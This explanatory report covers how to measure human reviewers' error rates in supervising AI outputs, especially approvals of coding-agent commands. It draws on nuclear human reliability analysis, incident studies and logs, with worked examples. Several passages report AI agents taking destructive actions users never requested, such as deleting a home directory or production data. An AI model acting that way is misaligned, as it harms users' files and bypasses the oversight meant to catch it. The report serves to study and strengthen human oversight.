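# Human error rates in supervising AI outputs: how they are measured and what data would establish them

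## What a reviewer's error rate is and why it is hard to know

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence have a person check the system's outputs before they take effect. This person, whatever their job title, is a reviewer, and can approve an output, correct it or send it back. Reviewers let some wrong outputs through. A reviewer's error rate is the number of wrong outputs they let through divided by the number of wrong outputs they review.

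Much safety planning depends on the reviewer's error rate. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Applying that test requires some idea of how much the overseers miss.

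One form of this work is approving the commands of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. In the basic arrangement described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve or reject a command or file change before carrying it out. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. In August 2026 the company began to replace the prompts with an automated check for new sessions on several of its plans. But the prompts return if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

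Checking a generated document, such as a medical report, a contract summary or a batch of new code, takes longer than checking a command. At Nuro, a customer Anthropic describes, agents work overnight and engineers find finished code changes to review in the morning. A reviewer gives one verdict on a command, but may catch two errors in a long document and miss a third.

Other reviewers grade or correct an AI's judgement. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads CT scans of the head, marks suspect regions and estimates the probability that the patient is bleeding. A radiologist looks at the same scan and either accepts the tool's reading or overrides it. People who mark an AI system's answers as right or wrong do much the same job with lower stakes.

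### Errors, opportunities and the two ways to be wrong

The basic measure of reviewer error is the human error probability (HEP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines it as the number of times people made a particular error divided by the number of opportunities they had to make it. An HEP applies only to a stated task under stated conditions, so human reviewers have no single error rate. The error count includes every error of the given type, whether the reviewer made a slip of the hand, forgot a step, judged badly or knowingly skipped the check.

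A reviewer can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong output or rejecting a sound one. Identifying these errors requires the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on the output, established independently of the reviewer being measured. Comparing each decision with the ground truth places it in one of four cells. The figures below are invented, for a reviewer (or a whole department) who has reviewed 100,000 outputs.

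| | Output is wrong | Output is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 150 (misses) | 97,510 | 97,660 |
| Reviewer rejects | 350 (catches) | 1,990 (false alarms) | 2,340 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are wrong, here 500 in 100,000, or 0.5%. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through, 150 of 500, or 30%. The catch rate is the remaining 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects, 1,990 of 99,500, or 2%. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both human error probabilities (HEPs), but they measure different errors and have different denominators.

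Most confusion about reviewers' error rates comes from the choice of denominator. A reviewer can miss an error only when an output is wrong, so the miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. For the reviewer in the table, it is 30%. Dividing the same 150 misses by all 100,000 outputs gives 0.15%, which makes the reviewer look far better. Overall accuracy is misleading in a similar way. This reviewer gives the correct verdict 97.86% of the time, but someone who accepted every output without reading it would be correct 99.5% of the time while missing every error.

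In the table, only 350 of the 2,340 outputs that this reviewer rejects are wrong, about 15%. When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer's objections are mostly false alarms, and colleagues may come to treat them that way.

### What the rate does to the number of errors

The number of errors that survive review follows from three quantities:

**errors that get through = outputs × prevalence × miss rate**

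If an AI system produces 100,000 outputs and 0.5% of them are wrong, there are 500 errors to catch. A reviewer who misses 30% of them lets 150 through, and one who misses 86% lets 430 through. Anthropic reported a miss rate of about 86% when it planted a dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, in a study that supported its own product decision. The statement "a person checks every output" in a safety plan can therefore describe a process that removes 350 errors or one that removes 70.

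It can also describe reviewers who spend very different amounts of time per error caught. If each check takes ten seconds, the 100,000 checks take about 278 hours. That is about 48 minutes of work for each error caught at a 30% miss rate, and almost four hours at 86%. An organisation that doesn't know its miss rate can't tell whether it should pay for more reviewing, better reviewing or an AI system that makes fewer errors. On the formula alone, halving the prevalence has the same effect as halving the miss rate.

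The formula counts all errors equally, though one of the 150 could do more damage than the other 149 together. It also requires a miss rate that holds for these outputs at this prevalence. A rate from a test in which half the items were wrong may not hold when one in 200 is wrong, because people who rarely see errors may look less carefully for them.

### Where the measurement of human error comes from

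Engineers were estimating rates of human error long before there were AI outputs to review, using a discipline called human reliability analysis (HRA). An analyst breaks a job into steps, identifies the errors that could occur at each step, and assigns each error a probability, adjusted for working conditions. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, treat HRA as one part of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a whole plant is to fail. Course slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission date the first such analyses to the 1950s, when staff at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. Alan Swain, a psychologist at Sandia, presented a Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a symposium in 1962. *Fifty years of THERP and human reliability analysis*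 (Boring, 2012) reports that Swain and his colleagues then spent the 1960s collecting data on human performance, mainly in nuclear weapons assembly. Swain and Guttmann later did the human reliability work for the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US government assessment of accident risk at nuclear plants, which brought the method to civilian nuclear power.

The nuclear industry had few human error rates for AI reviewers to adopt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Reliability Study* (1976) notes that the Reactor Safety Study had extrapolated from aerospace and weapons programmes, and quotes its admission that no actuarial database of human error rates in nuclear plants existed. Four years later, Swain and Guttmann still called their reliance on judgement "a regrettable state of affairs". Bell and Swain add that they had relatively little information on errors in interpretation and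 decision-making, the two activities that make up almost all of the work of reviewing an AI's output.

### Why missed errors stay invisible

Data on human error in nuclear plants are scarce, but a plant has a great advantage as a place to count errors. Suppose a technician forgets to reopen a valve after maintenance. The written procedure gives the correct position, so the ground truth is not in dispute. The valve also stays shut. Swain and Guttmann point out that a component disabled by an error stays that way until someone discovers it or its condition disturbs something else in the plant. An inspector could compare each valve with the procedure a week later and count both the errors and the opportunities for error.

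When a reviewer accepts a wrong AI output, often nobody learns the right answer, because the output is used without being checked again. A rejection usually leads somebody to redo the work or dispute the objection, which shows whether the reviewer was right. An organisation therefore tends to learn about the errors its reviewers catch and the false alarms they raise, but almost nothing about the errors they miss. To measure those, someone has to establish the correct verdict on outputs that have already been accepted, which can cost more than the original review and looks to whoever is paying like doing the job twice.

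The record of decisions doesn't help much by itself either. An approval log contains only the row totals of the table above, 97,660 accepted and 2,340 rejected, without separating sound outputs from wrong ones. Another reviewer who misses 430 of the 500 wrong outputs and rejects 2,270 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of about 2.3%, would have the same totals. Yet the first reviewer catches five times as many errors as the second.

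Harm reveals only some misses. Swain and Guttmann warn against equating an error with its consequences, and use the term "no-cost error" for one that happens to do no damage, such as spilling coffee on the control-room floor instead of the control panel. If a developer mistakenly approves the deletion of a folder that turns out to have a backup, the approval still belongs in the numerator of the error rate, but it will not lead to an incident report. Other misses cause damage months later in another department, where nobody connects it with the approval. Incident counts are therefore likely to understate the number of misses, and the size of the gap cannot be calculated from the counts alone.

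A reviewer's error rate is also hard to know because AI systems change every few months, and sometimes faster. An error rate for a manual valve, by contrast, can stay useful for as long as plants use that sort of valve. When Anthropic published a comparison of its automated safeguards with those of OpenAI's rival coding agent on 7 August 2026, it noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. A new model can change the reviewer's miss rate as well as the prevalence of errors. If it makes fewer crude errors, the ones that remain may be harder to spot, so the miss rate could rise even as the AI improves. Evidence also accumulates slowly. A reviewer who sees 100 outputs a day at a prevalence of 0.5% meets one wrong output every two days on average, and needs about 200 working days to meet a hundred of them, by which time the model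 under review may well have been replaced.

The last obstacle is that the reviewer may have no way of seeing the error. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the relevant cues be available and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. When a person approves commands, the cues themselves may be missing. Anthropic notes that the same upload of code can be routine or a leak of company secrets depending on its destination, and it built its automated check to look up whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A person who sees only the text of the command, and doesn't know the destination, cannot tell which it is by paying closer attention.

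Reviewers of documents and judgements more often lack expertise. A reviewer who doesn't know that a drug dose is dangerous will accept it every time without doubt, so repeating the check or asking how confident they are won't reveal the error. A second reviewer with the same training will probably accept it too, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Whoever establishes the ground truth needs more knowledge or more time than the reviewer, or must be able to wait and see what happens to the patient. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. For errors that reviewers lack the knowledge to detect, the miss rate is close to 100%, even if they follow every step of the procedure.

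## Deciding what counts as an error and as a chance to err

Two people can count the same reviewer's errors correctly and still get different rates. One may include a dangerous command that ran while the approval prompts were off, and the other may leave it out because nobody reviewed it. People measuring a miss rate should therefore write down what counts as an error and as a chance to err before they see the data.

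The meaning of "error" has shifted in medicine. *What do family physicians consider an error?* traces the most common definition in the medical literature to the psychologist James Reason, by way of a report from the US Institute of Medicine. Reason originally used "error" only for a planned action that fails to go as intended, and called the use of a wrong plan a "mistake". The Institute called both errors. A doctor who carries out the wrong treatment exactly as planned has made an error under the Institute's definition but not under Reason's.

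Nuclear analysts have a checklist for avoiding this. It is part of IDHEAS-ECA, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for calculating human error probabilities (HEPs). In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020) tell analysts to define the action before calculating its HEP. Analysts write down what success would look like, what follows from failure, and where the action begins and ends. They also record the procedure that applies, the cues that should prompt the person to act, and the time available.

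For a reviewer who approves an agent's commands, an error might be defined as allowing a command that would destroy or expose data when the user did not ask for that effect. Each such command that the agent proposes while the reviewer is responsible for approving commands would count as one opportunity for error. The opportunity would begin when the approval prompt appears and end when the command runs or the reviewer rejects it. A specialist who took no part in the review would establish the ground truth by running the command on a copy of the system.

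Whether a destructive action counts as an error depends partly on what the user asked for, because people sometimes want a folder deleted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) excludes requested destruction from its 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. When Anthropic graded sessions of its coding agent, it used two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a production database scores 7. A team that counts everything above 0 will measure a different miss rate from a team that starts at 7, unless reviewers spot minor and serious errors equally well.

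### What the existing taxonomies are good for

Reason sorted errors by where they arise. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) explains that a wrong plan is a mistake, however well the person carries it out, and that a right plan carried out wrongly is a slip or a lapse. Typing the wrong number is a slip, while a lapse happens in the person's head and is typically a failure of memory. A violation is deliberate. A reviewer who means to reject a command but clicks "approve" has made a slip, and one who means to look up an upload's destination but forgets has had a lapse. A reviewer who reads the command properly but wrongly concludes that it is harmless has made a mistake.

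This taxonomy is useful for finding causes but harder to apply to records, because an approval log contains the same entry for all of these errors. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), another paper on spreadsheets, recommends it for root cause analysis but cautions that researchers would still have to test whether people can apply it reliably to finished spreadsheets. The labels also vary in meaning between papers. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) groups lapses with mistakes, as failures of planning, so coders who rely on the names alone may be using different schemes.

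Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, classified errors by how much thinking the task takes. People do skill-based work almost automatically. In rule-based work they apply a known rule to a familiar situation, and in knowledge-based work they reason from general knowledge because no rule fits. When supervising an AI, approving the fortieth request to list files is skill-based, rejecting every command that contains a forced deletion is rule-based, and working out what an unfamiliar script will do is knowledge-based.

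Rasmussen's levels help predict which errors a task will produce. According to *Degradation and Failure Mechanisms of Complex Systems* (2021), tasks that need little conscious attention are very vulnerable to slips and lapses when something briefly diverts attention. *A New Era in Human Factors Engineering* (2024) predicts more rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes from work with large AI models, because wrong output can be hard to tell from correct output. This is a plausible expectation rather than a measurement. The levels suit experts better than beginners because, as *Thinking is Bad* points out, people without much expertise lack the stock of rules that the taxonomy assumes.

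The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), developed from aviation accident reports, also covers the organisation around the person. Its four layers are unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. If a developer approves a dangerous command without reading it, the approval is the unsafe act. Having to answer two hundred prompts a day would be a precondition. Unsafe supervision would include a manager knowing that the team doesn't read the prompts and letting it continue, and a release schedule that leaves no time for reading them would be an organisational influence. HFACS helps an investigator find who could change something. It is less useful for calculating an error rate, because one manager's decision may contribute to thousands of approvals and there is no obvious way to count the manager's opportunities to err.

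In IDHEAS-ECA, Xing and colleagues divide a task into five mental and social functions. Detection is noticing cues or gathering information, understanding is making sense of them, decision-making is selecting a response, action execution is carrying it out, and interteam coordination is the work between groups. A failure in a later function assumes that the earlier ones succeeded, so a failure of understanding means that the person had correctly detected the cues. An analyst can therefore assign every miss to the first function that failed and count it once.

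Without such a rule, the categories overlap. In *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, which uses Reason's categories, some errors fitted more than one. This overlap is harmless in a description of causes, but it makes the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

### Five ways to miss the same command

A coding scheme for missed AI errors can follow the order of IDHEAS-ECA and use Reason's distinction between deliberate and unintended failures. A good test case is a report, collected by Zhong and colleagues, of an agent that tried to delete a file named "~", which also stands for the user's home directory. The agent had not marked the character as a literal name, so the command deleted the home directory. Suppose the agent had needed approval first and the command still ran. The coder goes down the table and stops at the first row that fits.

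| Code | What happened | Type of failure | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the review on purpose | The reviewer had turned the prompts off, or had decided to approve everything unread | Deliberate; a violation if a rule required the review | Reduce the workload, enforce or change the rule, or add an automated check |
| Did not look | The reviewer pressed the approve key out of habit while reading another window | Detection | Send fewer prompts, and make the dangerous ones look different |
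| Looked but did not notice | The reviewer read the line but passed over the "~" | Detection | Display the folder and the number of files that the command would delete |
| Noticed but misjudged | The reviewer saw the "~" and took it for the file's name | Understanding or decision-making; a mistake | Train the reviewer, or pass such commands to someone who knows them |
| Judged rightly but did not act | The reviewer saw the danger but hit the wrong key, or left the rejection to a colleague | Action or coordination | Make deletions reversible, and settle who must reject |

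An organisation that doesn't classify its misses by cause may choose the wrong remedy. A course on special characters won't help a developer who was reading another window, nor will sending fewer prompts help a reviewer who believes that "~" is only a file name. Experiments with planted errors have found experts who notice an error and let it pass, as in the last row.

The category "looked but did not notice" is better split according to whether the sign of danger was on the screen. Zhong and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for permission to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A reviewer who reads the prompt with full attention still sees nothing wrong, so the label is accurate but misleading. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a similar principle in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They sorted 695 incidents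 into 12 kinds of failure, and split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done.

The hardest boundary to draw is between not looking and skipping on purpose, because it depends on whether the reviewer made a decision. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default, with some overlap between the answers. A third reported becoming less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. A miss that results from approving by default belongs in the first row, because the reviewer chose that policy. The same miss belongs in the second or third row if the reviewer's attention wore down over months without a decision to stop reading.

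Software can log whether the prompt appeared and how long the reviewer took to answer, which can reveal approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the command. Telling a failure to notice from a misjudgement usually requires asking the reviewer, preferably the same day and before they learn what the command did. Often this evidence won't exist. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents do. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely record approval requirements consistently enough to code them. Coders who have to guess will tend to choose whichever explanation they already believed, so the scheme needs a sixth code, "cannot tell", and anyone who publishes the results should report the share of cases given that code.

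### When nobody reviews at all

Skipped review is common enough that it could account for most of a miss rate. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of its agent's command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands (text instructions that control a computer), which lets matching commands run without a prompt. Some rules are harmless, such as one that covers only listing files. But Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same because an interpreter can run any code.

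Anthropic's wording leaves the denominator of those last two percentages unclear. About 48% of users had in effect removed the check on shell commands if the percentages are shares of all active users, or about 24% if they are shares of the users with a rule. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A few heavy users could account for much of the 25%, since it counts sessions. These figures predate Anthropic's decision to make its automated check the default, and that check now sets aside the broadest allow-rules.

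People who review agents' work carefully in one place may still skip review in another. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to prevent it either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. These self-reports come from a sample that does not represent all developers, and they can't establish causes, but they give little support to the idea that warning people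 about incidents will make them read the prompts.

Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do (some reports involved both). The 80 cases establish that auto-approval contributes to real damage, but not how often. They also can't show whether switching off the prompts makes a difference, even though their share of the reports, about 28%, is close to the 25% of sessions that start with the checks bypassed. The main reason is that nobody knows how many sessions of either kind produced the reports. The reports also cover 13 agent products, and only 97 of them concern Anthropic's. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, while the others describe attacks that someone demonstrated or flaws that had not yet hurt anybody.

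Whether switching off the prompts is a violation depends on the rules where the person works. *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data*, a study of construction accidents, defines a violation as a deliberate deviation from defined safety rules and operating procedures. Anthropic offers the bypass as a setting, so a freelancer who uses it on their own laptop has broken no rule, though it may be unwise. An employee who uses it commits a violation if their company requires a person to approve every command. If the company's administrator chose the setting for everybody, the decision belongs in the supervisory or organisational layer of HFACS.

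HFACS also separates routine violations, which are habitual and typically tolerated by the organisation, from exceptional ones, which leaders don't condone. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* describes the routine kind as "bending the rules". When half of a team has turned off the prompts and the manager knows, disciplining only the person whose agent deleted something treats a routine violation as an exceptional one. It also teaches the others to hide what they do, which damages the data. Coders therefore record the act as "skipped the review on purpose" and use a separate column to record whether it was a violation, naming the rule.

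### Choosing the denominator

Skipped reviews force a choice between two rates. Take 1,000 dangerous commands, of which 250 run in sessions without prompts. Reviewers see the other 750 and miss 30% of them, which is 225. Their miss rate when they review is 225 in 750, or 30%. The share of dangerous commands that get past the whole arrangement is 475 in 1,000, or 47.5%. In general, where *s* is the share of dangerous commands that nobody reviews and *m* is the miss rate for the rest:

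**share that gets through = s + (1 − s) × m**

Someone designing a better prompt needs *m*, but someone writing a safety case for the organisation needs the larger figure, because a dangerous command does as much damage when nobody reviews it as when a reviewer misjudges it. The formula uses the unreviewed share of dangerous commands, which may differ from the unreviewed share of sessions if people switch off the prompts mainly for safe work, or mainly for long and ambitious tasks.

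Even with the prompts on, the same misses can yield very different error rates, depending on the denominator. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the one dangerous command they were shown. To illustrate, assume that each session had 40 prompts and lasted two hours (both figures are invented).

| Denominator | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts | 910 ÷ 1,053 | 86.4% | How often does a dangerous command get past the reviewer? |
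| All prompts | 910 ÷ 42,120 | 2.2% | How often does a prompt end in a dangerous approval? |
| Sessions | 910 ÷ 1,053 | 86.4% | How many sessions contain a miss? |
| Hours | 910 ÷ 2,106 | 0.43 per hour | How many misses will an hour of work produce? |

Only the rate per dangerous prompt is the miss rate, meaning the share of dangerous commands that reviewers approve. Adding 40 harmless prompts to every session would halve the rate per prompt to 1.1% without stopping any more dangerous commands. A vendor could therefore lower the rate per prompt by asking for approval more often, which would probably make reviewers worse at catching dangerous commands.

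The rate per session equals the miss rate here only because Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session. If a session contained three, and a reviewer independently had a 30% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Rates per session are comparable only when the sessions contain similar numbers of dangerous commands. Rates per hour are useful for planning staffing and estimating damage, but they rise when the agent works faster, even if the reviewer's accuracy stays the same.

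The denominator can also be limited to selected cases. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. These percentages are not rates of harm across all sessions, since most sessions may never be flagged. They also do not count the dangerous commands that people rejected.

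A reviewer's measured error rate can depend on whether we count documents or the individual errors in them. Suppose a contract summary contains three errors, and the reviewer finds two and sends it back. The reviewer caught the only wrong document but missed one of its three errors, which may survive into the corrected version. Counting errors is more informative if the reviewer's job is to correct the text, but counting documents matches the decision of a reviewer who can only accept or reject it.

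### Checking that two coders agree

If two people apply the same definitions to the same misses and reach different codes, the resulting shares depend on who did the coding. The usual check is to have both code a sample separately and to calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

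Suppose coders A and B sort 50 missed commands according to whether the reviewer looked.

| | B: did not look | B: looked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: did not look | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| A: looked | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 40 of the 50 commands, or 80%. Coder A chose "did not look" for 26 commands (52%) and coder B for 24 (48%). If they had assigned their codes at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.52 of the commands, or about 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. Comparing only the totals would not show that the coders disagree about ten commands.

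Raw agreement is most misleading when one code dominates. Suppose the coders both choose "did not look" for 40 commands and split on the other ten as before. They still agree 80% of the time, but chance would now give about 82%, so kappa falls slightly below zero. A coder who marked every case "did not look" without reading any of them would have done about as well.

Wang and colleagues used this check on their first decision, which was whether an incident belonged in their study and, if not, which of three grounds excluded it. Two of them screened 50 cases independently and reached a kappa of 0.85. They then settled their disagreements by discussion and divided the remaining cases between them. Zhong and colleagues instead labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, compared the two sets of labels for the first 100, and refined the definitions as they reviewed the agent's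 output. This method is much faster, but people who correct a program's labels have already seen them, so their agreement with the program is weaker evidence than agreement between two coders who worked independently.

A low kappa is most useful as a guide to rewriting the codebook. If most disagreements are between "looked but did not notice" and "noticed but misjudged", the definitions of those two codes need an example each, or the coders should merge the codes. Xing and colleagues warn that the boundary between detection and understanding can be ambiguous. They count one such case as understanding, in which a person has read the indicators correctly and then seeks more information because the pieces don't fit together. After any change to the codebook, the coders need a fresh sample, because they will remember how they settled their disagreements on the old one.

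Coders can agree closely and still be wrong. If two coders both assume that a quick approval means the reviewer did not look, they will agree every time, but both may miscode an expert who recognises a familiar command at a glance. Coding some sessions with eye-tracking data would test the assumption.

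## What approval logs, audits and second reviews can show

Once an organisation has decided what counts as an error, it will usually look for its miss rate in records it already keeps, of which the approval log is the easiest to use. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Users rejected far more of the agent's plans (39%), in which it sets out what it intends to do before it starts.

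Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. But if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who made no errors would approve 99.9% of commands, more than the real users did.

### Why an approval rate is not an error rate

Approvals include misses as well as correct acceptances:

**approval rate = (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate) + prevalence × miss rate**

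The log supplies only the number on the left, and many combinations of the three unknowns on the right produce it. For example, if a reviewer approves 97% of commands and 0.1% of commands are dangerous, the log can't show whether the reviewer catches every dangerous command and rejects 2.9% of the sound ones, or catches none and rejects 3.0% of the sound ones.

The approval rate begins to limit the miss rate only when wrong outputs outnumber rejections. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous and the reviewer rejects 30. Even if all 30 rejections are correct, 20 dangerous commands got through, so the miss rate is at least 20 in 50, or 40%. In general:

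**miss rate ≥ 1 − (rejection rate ÷ prevalence)**

The table applies this to Anthropic's approval rates, with invented prevalences.

| Approval rate | Assumed prevalence | Miss rates that fit | False-alarm rates that go with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% (prompts, August) | 0.1% | 0% to 100% | 2.9% to 3.0% |
| 97% (prompts, August) | 5% | 40% to 100% | 0% to 3.2% |
| 93% (prompts, March) | 5% | 0% to 100% | 2.1% to 7.4% |
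| 93% (prompts, March) | 10% | 30% to 100% | 0% to 7.8% |
| 61% (plans) | 50% | 22% to 100% | 0% to 78% |

People may read plans more carefully than prompts, but the gap in rejection rates doesn't prove it, because the gap could also arise if more plans deserved rejection. A reviewer who misses 30% of bad items and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones would reject 3% of the prompts if 1.5% of them deserved it, and 39% of the plans if 54% of them did. The 54% isn't absurd, since a plan can deserve rejection for being clumsy or beside the point.

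The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't establish that users became careless about danger. If 0.1% of commands are dangerous, approving all of them instead of none would raise the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so almost all of the rise would have to come from safe commands. Perhaps the agent proposed fewer things that people didn't want, or users stopped making needless objections. Some of the users who rejected more commands may also have switched to the automated check, which would have removed their rejections from the count.

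A log of manual approvals also over-represents beginners and omits the commands that nobody reviewed. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users of Anthropic's agent let about 20% of their sessions run with full automatic approval, and people grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

### Overrides, review times and review counts

An override is a decision to reject or change what the AI proposed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists rejection rates, edit rates and approval times among the evidence that human approval of an agent's actions is more than a formality. If all three are close to zero, the approval probably is a formality. High values are less conclusive, because people override for many reasons. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% chose a misunderstood task and only 34% chose a risky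 or destructive command. Many rejected commands are presumably safe but not what the person wanted.

A count of overrides also mixes caught errors with false alarms. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions include an action that the automated check blocked, and calls this evidence that the check is doing real work. In an earlier test on Anthropic's own traffic, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶). False alarms alone could therefore account for Gusto's 10%. They could also account for the overrides when a manager reports that reviewers override the AI in 10% of cases.

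Very short review times can reveal that reviewers approved work without reading it, but long ones are ambiguous because the reviewer may have been doing something else. The time a code change waits for approval is ambiguous for the same reason. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company's pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes are merged into the main codebase. Requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments, which suggests some engagement, but nobody knows how much of the extra time reviewers spent reading.

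Counts of completed reviews have a similar weakness. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for most of it. The paper also reports fewer human comments per thousand lines of code and suggests that reviewers may be paying less attention. That is plausible, but the measure also falls when changes get longer and the number of comments on each stays the same. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

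*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. Such records can establish the share of work that nobody reviewed, but a safety case also needs the number of errors that reviewers caught in the rest, which the records don't contain.

### Reverts, corrections and court cases

If reviewers miss more errors, more errors should cause problems later. Researchers could test this at their own company, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer using AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share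 that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

Yet reverts, in which someone undoes a merged change, declined slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the weeks after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. The lost reviews may have caught very little, or automated review may have made up for them, since its coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

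Their caution about revert rates is justified, because a missed error leads to a revert only if somebody notices the damage, traces it to the right change and decides to undo that change rather than patch it. Overstretched people do all three less often. If the miss rate doubles while the chance that anyone reverts a given miss halves, the revert rate does not change.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on overloaded review, gives a simple formula for the errors that review catches and misses. If *V* is the number of outputs, *p* the share that are wrong and *d* the chance that review detects an error, an institution observes *V* × *p* × *d* errors and overlooks *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*). With 100,000 outputs, 0.5% of them wrong, and a detection rate of 70%, the institution records 350 errors and overlooks 150. If the volume doubles and the detection rate halves, it overlooks 650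 errors but still records 350, so its quality report looks unchanged.

Official corrections are an even less complete record. A *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues searched medical papers for references to works that don't exist. According to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part, the team identified 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 articles. Authors, editors and peer reviewers had presumably handled each article. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the articles when the team checked in February. A count of corrections and retractions would therefore have found fewer than 60 of the 2,810.

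The best-known list of failures to check an AI's work comes from court cases. By May 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database had identified 1,398 decisions about invented citations and other AI-generated errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of the errors are in judges' own orders.

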